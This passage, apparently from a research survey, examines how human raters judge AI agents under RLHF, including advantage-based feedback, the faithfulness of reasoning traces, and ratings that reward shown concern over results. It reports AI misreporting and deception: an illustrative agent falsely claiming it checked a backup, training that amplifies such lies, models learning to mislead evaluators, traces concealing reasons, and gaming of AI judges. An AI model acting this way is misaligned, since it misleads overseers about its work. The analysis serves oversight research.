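Regret can also differ from decision quality, which depends on what the agent could have known. If the backup was already damaged when Agent A checked it, we could treat the damage as bad luck or as part of the state of the disk. If we treat it as part of the state, deleting the folder was a bad action and has high regret, even though the check gave no sign of a problem. The formula fairly measures decision quality only if nothing in the state was hidden from the agent.

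### What raters expect of the agent

The standard regret model compares each action with the best one available. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people also compare an agent's actions with its own past behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). Some saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green squares, some an "alright" dog that avoided them by a long route, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest safe route.

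After two rounds, every dog took the long safe route. The researchers compared feedback on the route's first step, which was the same for all three groups.

| How the dog had behaved before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step if it improved on bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. Feedback for the bad dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

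MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with a version of advantage that replaces the best possible behaviour with the agent's current behaviour, $\pi$:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and a trainer scores each one by comparing it with the agent's usual choice. The middle action earns +5 when the agent usually chooses the worst action, but −5 once it usually chooses the best. Trainers who give feedback this way can encourage an agent towards a half-right answer and later towards a better one.

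The formula explains only part of the result. The "alright" dog was repeating itself, so the formula predicts feedback of about zero, but the feedback was clearly negative. People may have judged both whether the dog was improving and whether it was taking the best route. They may also have thought that the improving dog was trying harder. The experiment didn't measure this, so it can't show whether the intentions people attributed to the dogs affected their feedback.

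An agent can unlearn good behaviour if developers treat such feedback as a fixed measure of how good an action is. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes how a trainer may reward improved behaviour generously, then stop once the agent does it consistently. An algorithm designed on the assumption that good behaviour is always rewarded would then rate that behaviour as worthless.

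Ratings of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up, could have the same problem, because users may stop rewarding care that they have come to expect. Comparisons between two answers to the same request should be less affected, since both answers have the same baseline, $V^{\pi}(s)$, which cancels out.

Raters' preferences also depend on how they expect the agent to behave in future. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an imperfect one might go over the edge. Raters who assume perfect driving, as they do under the regret model, will choose the cliff road, and training may then teach that choice to a car that can't drive the road safely.

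Dandekar and colleagues found in their human study that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. They therefore recommend giving raters a realistic idea of what the agent will be able to do after training. These beliefs concern competence rather than motives, but here too raters respond to what they think of the agent as well as to what it did.

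### Reading preferences about decisions as preferences about results

The standard method for training a reward model assumes that people's preferences reflect the rewards in the behaviour they saw. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people are judging decisions instead, the model learns an approximation of advantage, which developers then use as if it were reward.

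This is less harmful than it sounds. If the model learns advantage perfectly, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent that maximizes the total still behaves optimally. It may even learn faster, because each score takes the long-term consequences into account.

The trouble arises because comparisons between paths of equal length can't show whether every step's learned score is too high or too low by the same amount. An agent may go around in circles earning points and never finish its task if the scores are too high, or end a task it should continue if they are too low. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations comparing agents that added up the learned scores with agents that chose the highest-scoring action each time. Performance differed in only 75, and the direction of this error correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of them. Showing the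 reward model examples in which nothing more happens after the task ends reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The same paper suggests why RLHF works well for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of each reply separately, even though a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. This would be short-sighted if the scores were rewards, but it is right if they are advantages, because a rater who judges the decision has already considered where the reply will lead. This argument depends on raters of chatbots following something like regret, which the van experiments don't establish.

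A worse failure can occur when a reward model learns that a situation is valuable but not that its value comes from what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an unpleasant preparatory state, with a reward of −1, to reach a valuable goal. After reaching the goal, it returns to a starting state that is hard to leave. If the goal is worth 100 and the agent needs 100 attempts on average to leave the starting state, the best strategy earns about 0.97 per step.

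Suppose raters approve of reaching the preparatory state because they know what comes next, and the reward model gives that state a score of 5. Staying there earns 5 points per step, while continuing to the goal earns only about 1. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method can produce this failure when raters compare single steps and count future rewards, even if the raters are right about the future.

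A similar case occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained with a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The reward function scored being at the top highly because it was progress, and the agent could collect that score indefinitely.

Agents that do office work could fail in the same way. If raters approve of Agent A's backup check because it makes the deletion safer, and developers add a reward for every check, an agent could get more reward by checking repeatedly than by freeing disk space. Process-based supervision would have this problem even if raters never fell for a false claim or a lucky result. One remedy is to score each step against the best available alternative, so that a second, pointless check counts as a wasted step. Another is to change what the reward model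 assumes about raters. An earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), shows that a system can work out people's goals from choices that depend on expected future rewards, even when those expectations are wrong, provided it models the choices as depending on those expectations.

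## What reasoning traces do to a rater's judgment

The van in the delivery game wrote nothing, so people could judge only its moves. Many AI models now write pages of reasoning before they answer, and reading that reasoning may change how a rater judges the answer. The evidence on this is closer to real rating than most of the evidence so far, because people read text written by AI models, though researchers edited it first in some experiments. The readers were students and paid online participants, not professional raters.

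### What a trace is

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, its answer depends partly on the trace, which is why traces can make answers more accurate. But the calculation that picks each token happens inside the network, and the text doesn't have to describe that calculation. A trace may therefore be essential to getting the answer and still leave out why the model chose it.

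Users often don't see the trace itself. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary.

A trace helps a rater only if it is faithful, the rater can follow it, and the rater checks it. Any one of these conditions can fail without the others, so making a trace easier to read won't make it faithful, and even a faithful trace is little use to a rater who skims it. Suppose Agent C writes in its trace, "I've checked the backup" and "I don't want the user to lose anything." A rater can use the log to find out that the claim about the backup is false, but not to find out whether concern for the user affected what the agent did.

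### How faithful traces are

Researchers usually test a trace's faithfulness by planting something that sways the answer and then checking whether the trace mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this with hints in 2025. When reasoning models relied on a hint, their traces mentioned this less than 20% of the time, according to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, ran a version closer to office work. They gave 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. This evidence either stated the leaning or implied it, and appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, such as the user's emails.

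When an answer followed the user's leaning, the trace sometimes included a decision to tailor it. For every model, this was less common when evidence of the leaning came from a tool rather than a user message, and when the model had to infer the leaning. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. Agents get much of their information from tools, so their traces may be incomplete in the situations where raters most need them.

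Traces can mislead in other ways. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine open-weight models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, and the traces often continued well past that point. A reader would take the later text for deliberation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained only on valid solutions to grade-school mathematics problems still wrote invalid traces for 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems. A rater who finds a mistake in a trace therefore can't conclude that the answer is wrong. The 31.6% figure doesn't measure faithfulness, since an invalid trace could accurately record bad reasoning.

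Traces do contain information about how a model decides, even if they omit some of what influenced it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its behaviour in similar cases. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, and the conclusion also held for reasoning traces.

The newest models may be harder to understand from their traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness in different ways and that no leading developer reports a full set of tests. No single test catches every problem, so a full set would have to cover traces that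 justify an answer the model had already settled on, traces whose words help the model compute without describing the computation, and traces with information hidden in their wording. Training that penalizes a model for what it writes in its trace can also encourage it to hide its reasons.

### Whether people can follow a trace

Reasoning traces can be hard to read because of their length. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that averages over 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions, which is roughly 11,000 words, or about 45 minutes of reading. In the paper's study, 18 people understood traces better and with less effort when an interactive diagram replaced the raw text.

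Summaries are easier to read, but they can seem more complete than they are. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, had four groups of 25 people rate different kinds of reasoning from 1 to 5. One group read raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1, and another read summaries of them in under 100 words. People rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 for the raw traces and 4.55 for the summaries. They also agreed more strongly that the summaries had "no major gaps or missing reasoning steps" (4.54 against 3.33), although a summary that short must leave out most of the steps. People seem to have judged completeness by how easy the text was to read.

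Even people who read a short trace closely may misunderstand how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces for easy mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded which deletions made the model write a different later sentence. They showed 80 people a later sentence and asked which one of four earlier sentences had changed it when deleted. People picked the right one 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody got half of the questions right, and taking longer didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

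This test is strict and perhaps odd. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When that sentence was deleted, the model instead began with a question about what to find first. A reader could miss this effect and still notice a wrong sum. The results are good evidence that people can't tell from a trace which sentences caused later ones, but they don't show that people can't check its arithmetic.

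People also check reasoning traces in different ways. In interviews reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some started with the model's plan, some went to the key assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign of difficulty. Several checked steps against a web search or their own knowledge. Two raters who have read the same trace may therefore have judged quite different parts of it.

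### Whether a trace helps people catch wrong answers

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces help people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to read an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

Each participant saw eight problems and DeepSeek R1's answers to them, four right and four wrong, and said whether each answer was correct. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, and arguments both for and against it.

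| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The trace made people much more willing to accept right answers, but it didn't help them reject wrong ones. They accepted 76.0% of right answers with the trace and 60.9% without it. They rejected 46.0% of wrong answers with the trace and 45.8% without it, while people who saw arguments for and against rejected 53.1%. The acceptance rates come from another table in the paper and, combined with the overall accuracies, imply slightly different rejection rates of about 45% with the trace and 47% without it.

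In Palod and colleagues' figures, traces increased acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones. This doesn't fit very well with their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. If a trace were merely persuasive, people would accept more wrong answers too. People also told right answers from wrong ones as well with the trace as with the arguments for and against (last column).

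The paper also states that traces "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. But it defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and that share was, if anything, slightly lower with the trace (41.9%) than without it (47.3%).

Whether the trace or the two-sided argument is better depends on which mistakes do more harm. People shown the trace accepted about 7 percentage points more of the right answers, while people shown the two-sided argument rejected about 7 percentage points more of the wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers usually matters more for oversight, because a rater is there to catch bad work.

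However, each of these groups made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a 7-point difference is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The 15-point rise in accepting right answers is a little over two standard errors. The trace's advantage over the bare answer in helping people tell right from wrong is about one and a half standard errors. These calculations make the differences look more reliable than they are, because they treat several judgments by one person as independent. The study is therefore weak evidence either way about whether traces inform people.

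### When a trace feels helpful

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't. Combining these figures with the accuracy and false trust in each case gives the following estimates.

| Reader's view of the trace | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
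|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Not helpful | 53% | 22% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, so "persuasive but not informative" is a fair description of those traces. Almost all of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from cases where the trace didn't satisfy them, perhaps because it looked confused or kept changing direction, which made them suspicious. If so, tidying up the traces could make them more pleasant to read but remove the main thing that made them useful. The summaries were less informative than the full traces, which is consistent with this explanation.

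The causation might run the other way, though. People rated the trace's helpfulness after judging the answer, so someone who had already decided the answer was wrong may have called the trace unhelpful for that reason.

Most participants probably didn't read the full traces carefully. Palod and colleagues expected the study to take about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes per problem, and R1 can write thousands of words on a hard one. The results may mostly show how people respond to the look of a long trace. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about careful reading, but it makes the participants more like paid raters with a quota.

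### Formats that people like

Developers can also choose how to lay out the reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 people, using arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had solved. To see whether people could find mistakes, the researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the traces.

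| Format | Preferred overall | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Filled-in template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

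The most popular format for reasoning traces was a plan followed by its solution, but people located errors far more often in plain step-by-step text and saw fewer errors that weren't there. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that make errors easiest to check for.

That is true of the top choice, but the plan beat plain text by only 13 votes to 11. Participants also picked plain text most often as the format that made errors easiest to detect, so they had some idea of what worked. They were less accurate about which format best helped them locate errors. They thought it was the list of subproblems, which came close to plain text but produced the most false alarms.

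Each participant saw each format only once in this task, so the differences in false alarms reflect the answers of a few people. The traces also averaged only about four steps, so the results are little evidence of how people would handle 11,000 words. Still, the gap in locating errors is large enough to take seriously. A developer who adopted the display raters said they liked best could end up with one in which raters missed more than 40% of errors.

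### Agreeing with the verdict

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers moral problems, on which readers have their own opinions, rather than the technical problems in the studies by Palod and Lim. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers took sound reasoning written by GPT-4V, left some of it unchanged, and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction, or adding an invented detail.

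Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and trust was lower among people who reported an error (a correlation of −0.45). People who noticed a planted flaw rated their trust at 1.99, while those who missed it rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. The study did not assign people to notice or miss the flaw, so some may have looked for an error because they already distrusted the system.

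Missing steps were the hardest flaw to spot. People reported an error in 39% of traces with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and 15.5% of sound traces. Agent B's flaw in the disk example is a missing step, so raters may overlook it, because a trace that never mentions the backup contains no false sentence for them to catch.

Confident wording also made people less critical. When the researchers added words such as "clearly" and "definitely", reports of errors fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, while average trust stayed at 2.70. A developer who only surveyed raters about trust would therefore miss the effect.

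Park and colleagues also varied whether the verdict matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the situations. This lets us compare flawed reasoning that has a good verdict with sound reasoning that has a bad one.

| Reasoning | Verdict matches: reported an error | Verdict matches: trust | Verdict doesn't match: reported an error | Verdict doesn't match: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 4.45 | 27% | 1.97 |
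| Missing step | 31% | 3.72 | 48% | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 3.10 | 82% | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 3.02 | 78% | 1.43 |

People trusted a system more when it invented a detail but reached the expected verdict (3.02) than when it reasoned soundly to the other verdict (1.97). A mismatched verdict lowered trust by about 2.5 points when the reasoning was sound, while the worst reasoning flaw lowered it by about 1.4 points when the verdict matched.

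People also reported more errors when the verdict was mismatched, by 17 to 27 points in every row. The supervisors of Dutch trainee doctors similarly found more faults in the same reasoning after a patient came to harm. But here the reasoning itself differed, because it had to argue for a different conclusion. A reader who is sure an action is wrong has some reason to think an argument for it must contain a mistake, even if they can't find it.

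Park and colleagues describe the link between agreement and trust as a failure of scrutiny. That is partly right, but the link is also partly sensible, because the trust question was about similar judgments in future, and someone who can judge the verdict directly has good evidence about those. Such trust is dangerous when the AI is right for a bad reason. An invented detail that supported the correct verdict this time may support a wrong one next time, and about half of the readers who saw an invented detail didn't report it.

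### Credit for meaning well

Palod, Lim and Park measured whether people believed an answer, found a mistake or trusted a system, but none of them measured whether people give credit for good intentions despite a bad result. Someone who accepts a wrong physics answer because the trace looks diligent believes the answer is right. A rater giving credit for good intentions would have to know that the files are gone and still raise the agent's mark because its trace showed concern for them.

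A trace that influences a rater who doesn't know the result may not influence one who does. In the physics case, the trace affects the judgment by changing what the reader believes about the result, and it can't do that once the reader knows the result. A rater might still give the agent some credit for the trace, either because they value the intention or because they take it as a sign of careful work. They might also give no credit, or judge the agent more harshly if the concern in the trace now looks like a pretence.

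Park and colleagues' table comes closest to a test, and it hints that good intentions may earn a system less trust when its verdict doesn't match. Sound reasoning earned up to 1.4 points more trust than flawed reasoning when the verdict matched, but only about half a point more when it didn't. However, trust was already near the bottom of the scale after a mismatched verdict, so flawed reasoning couldn't lower it much further. The table also has no equivalent of Agent A's 1% loss, which was a good decision with bad luck, because a wrong moral verdict is itself a bad decision.

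The missing experiment would pair both good and bad traces with both good and bad results. It could extend the experiment proposed earlier, in which raters judge the same deletion with a randomly assigned ending. In this version, the agent would never check the backup, and raters would know that 20% of such deletions lose data. Researchers would also randomly assign one of two traces. In one, the agent would express concern about the user's files, and in the other, it would express interest only in finishing quickly. In neither would it claim to have checked the backup.

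The most telling comparison would be between the concerned agent that lost the files and the indifferent one that didn't. If $S$ is the average score for each version, then

$$S_{\text{concerned, lost}} - S_{\text{indifferent, saved}} = (\text{effect of the trace}) - (\text{effect of the result})$$

where each effect is an average over both versions of the other factor. A positive difference would mean that displayed intention counted for more than the outcome, at least for these traces and this size of loss.

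Half of the raters should also see the log. They would know that the agent hadn't checked, so they would learn nothing more about the risk it took from the trace. If they still scored the concerned agent higher for the quality of its decision, they would be giving it credit for how it sounded. Raters without the log could take concern as a sign that the agent had probably checked, so they would have some reason to score it higher. Asking all raters whether they thought the agent had checked, and what they thought it was trying to do, would help separate these explanations.

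The two traces would need to be equally long and confident, since Park and colleagues found that tone alone changes how closely people look. Ideally, researchers would run a real model on the same task many times until they had pairs with the same actions but different reasoning. They could also add a third trace with Agent C's false claim to have checked the backup, to see whether raters who can read the log punish the lie or still reward the concern.

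## When a display of good intent earns more than a good result

Raters who know that an agent lost the files may or may not give it credit for sounding concerned. When raters don't know the result, they have to judge the agent by its actions and words, and many see only the words. A careless agent that writes the right thing can then get a higher rating than a careful one. The evidence comes from mathematical models, people judging real AI output, and people reading scripted chatbot conversations.

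### What counts as a display

A *display of good intent* is wording that presents an AI as well-meaning. It includes claims of care, stated concern for the user, apologies, and admissions of doubt, which make the AI look honest about its limits. Other wording can also raise a rating, but a rater would need different evidence to tell when it is misleading.

| Wording | Example | What could show that it is false |
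|---|---|---|
| Display of good intent | "I don't want you to lose anything" | Very little, apart from how the AI behaves in other cases |
| Flattery | "Your folders are beautifully organized" | Someone else's opinion of the folders |
| Confident style | "This is definitely safe" | A record of how often such statements turn out to be right |
| Claim about what was done | "I checked the backup" | The log |

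One sentence can both claim that the AI did something and express concern for the user, as in "I checked the backup because I don't want you to lose anything." Raters' approval of such a sentence doesn't show whether they liked the claim or the concern.

### How a preference becomes an incentive

Suppose raters see only an agent's closing message and don't know whether the files survived. They approve 90% of runs where the agent says it checked and 60% of runs where it doesn't. The developer gives one point for each approval and subtracts 0.1 for the time a check takes. On average, Agent A, which checks and says so, earns 0.8 points per run. Agent B, which neither checks nor claims to, earns 0.6. Agent C, which falsely claims to have checked, earns 0.9.

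Raters can reasonably reward a run for claiming a check if most such claims are true when they start rating, because runs that claim a check are then safer on average. But training changes how often the claims are true.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to total 100%. The table applies this to a model that starts with 5% false claims, using $\beta = 0.05$ for light training and $\beta = 0.02$ for heavy training. In the last column, the developer also checks a random fifth of the claims against the log and gives no reward to those found false.

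| | Before training | Light training | Heavy training | Heavy training with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and says so | 60% | 61% | 7% | Over 99% |
| Doesn't check or claim to | 35% | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Falsely claims a check | 5% | 38% | 93% | Under 1% |
| Runs that raters approve | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of losing data | 8.6% | 8.3% | 18.6% | 1.0% |

Light training leaves the files about as likely to be lost as before, even though approval rises and unexplained deletions almost disappear, because the model mostly replaces those deletions with false claims. Heavy training more than doubles the original risk. The approval rate is the same with and without audits, so a developer who watched only that number couldn't tell a model that loses data 1% of the time from one that loses it 19%.

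These numbers are invented, and real training is messier. Training can't reinforce false claims in a model that never makes them, and raters who kept finding lost files would presumably stop believing the messages. Still, the example requires only that checking take a little effort and that raters be unable to tell true claims from false ones.

If the developer audits false claims with probability $q$, a false claim earns $0.9(1-q)$ on average. Honest checking earns more when

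$$0.9(1-q) < 0.8, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

So the developer would have to compare a little over 11% of claims with the log. Adding a fine of 9.1 points for each exposed false claim would reduce this to just over 1%. But large fines could make an agent reluctant to report checks it really did, in case an auditor misread the log.

The threshold is higher when the agent has no access to the backup. It can stay silent and earn 0.6 or lie and earn 0.9, so lying earns more on average unless the developer audits at least a third of claims. Raters could lower the threshold by approving more admissions from agents that couldn't check. If they approved 80% of them, auditing one claim in nine would again be enough to remove the advantage of lying.

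Audits also have to catch false claims. Shah and colleagues list, as one risk of misaligned AI, a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. If audits catch only half of false claims, the developer has to audit twice as many runs. If they catch fewer than one in nine, even auditing every run won't make honesty earn more reward than false claims.

Logs can't disprove a statement of concern, but the statement has to raise approval a lot to earn more than honest checking. Suppose an agent skips the check and writes only "I know how much these files matter to you." That sentence would have to raise its approval from 60% to over 80%. If it helped careful agents just as much, training would add it to every agent's messages without changing the gap between careful and careless agents. Such statements do the most damage when raters accept them as a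 substitute for the work.

### Inflating the result or paying to be believed

Lang and colleagues prove a more general result about raters who see only part of what happened. Let $J$ be the average return an agent really produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average return its raters believe it produces. The difference is the raters' average overestimate, $E^+$, minus their average underestimate, $E^-$:

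$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

RLHF trains the agent to maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$. If the resulting behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but has a lower true return $J$, then $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger than it is for the best behaviour, so raters must overestimate the agent more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when an agent looks better and raters overestimate it more. They call it *overjustification* when raters underestimate an agent less but its true return is lower because it gave up something valuable to make a good impression. Their definition of deception doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

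Deceptive inflation covers the hidden error messages described earlier. To explain overjustification, Lang and colleagues imagine a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could summarize last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the meeting to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour going through the old work in detail. The advisor learns more about the student's efforts, but the research suffers.

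They also simulated an agent that has to install software. A successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, but the agent can turn on a long report that the user would prefer not to see. Training produced an agent that always wrote the long report when the simulated rater treated a silent log as only 10% likely to mean success, and one that skipped the installation when the rater treated it as 90% likely.

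The backup example can produce both problems. Take a rater who believes 90% of claims to have checked, again assuming that a check lowers the return by 0.1 and losing the files lowers it by 10. Agent A's true average return is −0.2, but to this rater it looks like −0.38, because the claim might be false. Agent C's return also looks like −0.38, but is really −2. Agent A could therefore improve its rating by providing proof of the check, such as a screen recording, as long as doing so lowered its return by less than 0.18. Under Lang and colleagues' definition this is overjustification, since a fully informed rater wouldn't need the proof. But this rater isn't fully informed and could only tell Agent A from Agent C by the proof, so some of what the theory counts as waste may be a reasonable way for an agent to get its claims believed.

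Lang and colleagues tested one possible remedy, telling the training system what raters believe when they see each kind of log. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors, because the training system couldn't tell from the ratings that raters would object. The remedy also requires an accurate model of what raters believe, which would be hard to get for real people.

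### Training that made wrong answers convincing

The best-known human evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), though later work has weakened it. The paper compared people's judgments of AI output before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. Another ten, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

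| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' output more often, although it was barely more accurate. The models had learned to argue for wrong answers more consistently and invent more plausible evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few simple tests. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. Developers who audit claims face a similar risk, because a model can learn to pass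 an audit it can predict.

These evaluators judged real AI output, which makes the study more relevant than most. But, as with the robot hand, they were misled about whether the work was correct. The study didn't test whether they gave a model credit for meaning well.

The training also had serious faults, according to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. The reward model for the story questions was never given the story. The model being trained was given only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check whether its answers were right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

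They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products. They object that the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, which seems right.

The faulty version is still informative about raters who score messages without the log, much as its reward model scored arguments without the story. The model learned to get more answers right when the reward could depend on the facts, but otherwise it could only improve the impression it made. The missing story isn't the whole explanation, though. Chandna and colleagues removed the full stories again while keeping the newer model. That model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

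### Agreement, effort and doubt

*Sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, is closer to flattery than to a display of good intent, but raters' preferences can spread it in the same way. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research by Sharma and others in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates. A reward model trained on such choices learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality. Raters who know the facts could compare wrong answers that agree with the user against correct answers that don't, and their choices would teach a reward model the difference. The paper's claim that no amount of preference data can solve the problem is therefore too pessimistic.

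The evidence that raters' preferences make models more sycophantic is also less conclusive than it may seem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. It proposes a training method that prevents agreement from increasing but otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. Developers could limit apologies or statements of concern in the same way. Limiting claims of having checked would be a bad idea, though, because it would also penalize a model that had started checking more often and truthfully said so.

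Visible effort can mislead raters too, because length is easier to see than quality. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange produced longer but worse answers. They also cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long or assertive. AI judges have a similar weakness. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's reasoning text can make them more likely to conclude that the agent succeeded.

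If people like assertive answers, admitting doubt may lower a rating. Suppose Agent A adds that the backup could still be damaged, and its approval falls from 90% to 85%. Its reward then drops from 0.8 to 0.75, so training will tend to remove the warning. An agent gains nothing by faking such an admission, which makes it fairly believable but may also lead training to remove it.

### Apologies and friendliness

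The most detailed evidence on apologies comes from *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025). Its 162 participants saw scripted conversations in which a chatbot gave a user, Alice, a wrong reservation time, a made-up citation, or career advice based on her sex. Alice complained, and the chatbot apologized and corrected itself. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. One kind said only "I'm sorry", another also explained the error, and a third expressed concern about its effect on Alice. The correction was the same each time.

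Overall, people preferred explanations to expressions of concern, and preferred either to a bare apology. Comparing concern with the bare apology is the best test of displayed intention, because an explanation also gives the user information. People significantly preferred concern to the bare apology after the wrong time and the biased advice. After the made-up citation, preferences for the three apologies did not differ significantly.

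Most participants didn't think chatbots had intentions or feelings. The average score on a seven-point scale of such beliefs was 2.39, and about two thirds of participants' comments described chatbots as lacking human qualities. People who thought chatbots were less capable of thinking and planning were more likely to choose the apology that expressed concern. The researchers tested many relationships, so this one could be due to chance. If it holds up, a display of good intent can raise a rating even among people who don't believe there is any intention behind it. Ratings would then depend more on the intention a chatbot displays than on the intention people attribute to it.

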